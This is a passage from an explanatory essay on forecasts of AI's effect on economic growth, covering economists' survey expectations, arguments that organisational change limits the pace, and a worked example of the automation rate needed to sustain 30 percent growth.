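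Most economists still expect growth closer to the slow model. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked economists and other groups what would happen under different rates of AI progress. Even in a scenario where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical work by 2030, the economists' typical forecast for American growth stayed in single digits. Differences between forecasters came more from what they thought capable AI would do to the economy than from how soon they expected it.

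That survey covers AI, which the 2018 survey that Davidson relied on never mentioned. Economists who expect moderate growth can therefore no longer be dismissed as not having considered that AI might speed up growth. They may still be relying on experience with technologies that needed people.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They still call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on work that someone can check, such as a proof or a program, and its performance on open-ended work.

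The slow reorganisation of firms is a stronger objection in 2026 than doubts about what AI can do, because rapid progress in AI doesn't answer it, but it is hard to quantify. A new firm designed around AI has nothing to reorganise, and competition could spread its methods faster than existing firms would have adopted them. This can happen in software and consulting, but it is much harder where a new firm needs a licence, a power connection or the trust of patients.

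Critics and proponents make different forecasts but now agree on several points. Ben Jones, a critic, wrote in his review that AI could in theory change the path of growth if it automated everything, which is close to what Trammell and Korinek found. Davidson, a proponent, accepts in his second report that physical inputs would limit output even if thinking were unlimited. Trammell, who helps run the Stanford tracker, sees little sign of rapid automation in the economic data so far.

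They still disagree about how quickly AI will automate the last tasks. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, businesses must automate 23 percent of the remaining tasks every year to keep growth at 30 percent. After ten years, about 7 percent of the original tasks are left, presumably those with the greatest technical, managerial and regulatory obstacles. Businesses would have to automate nearly a quarter of these in the eleventh year to maintain that growth.
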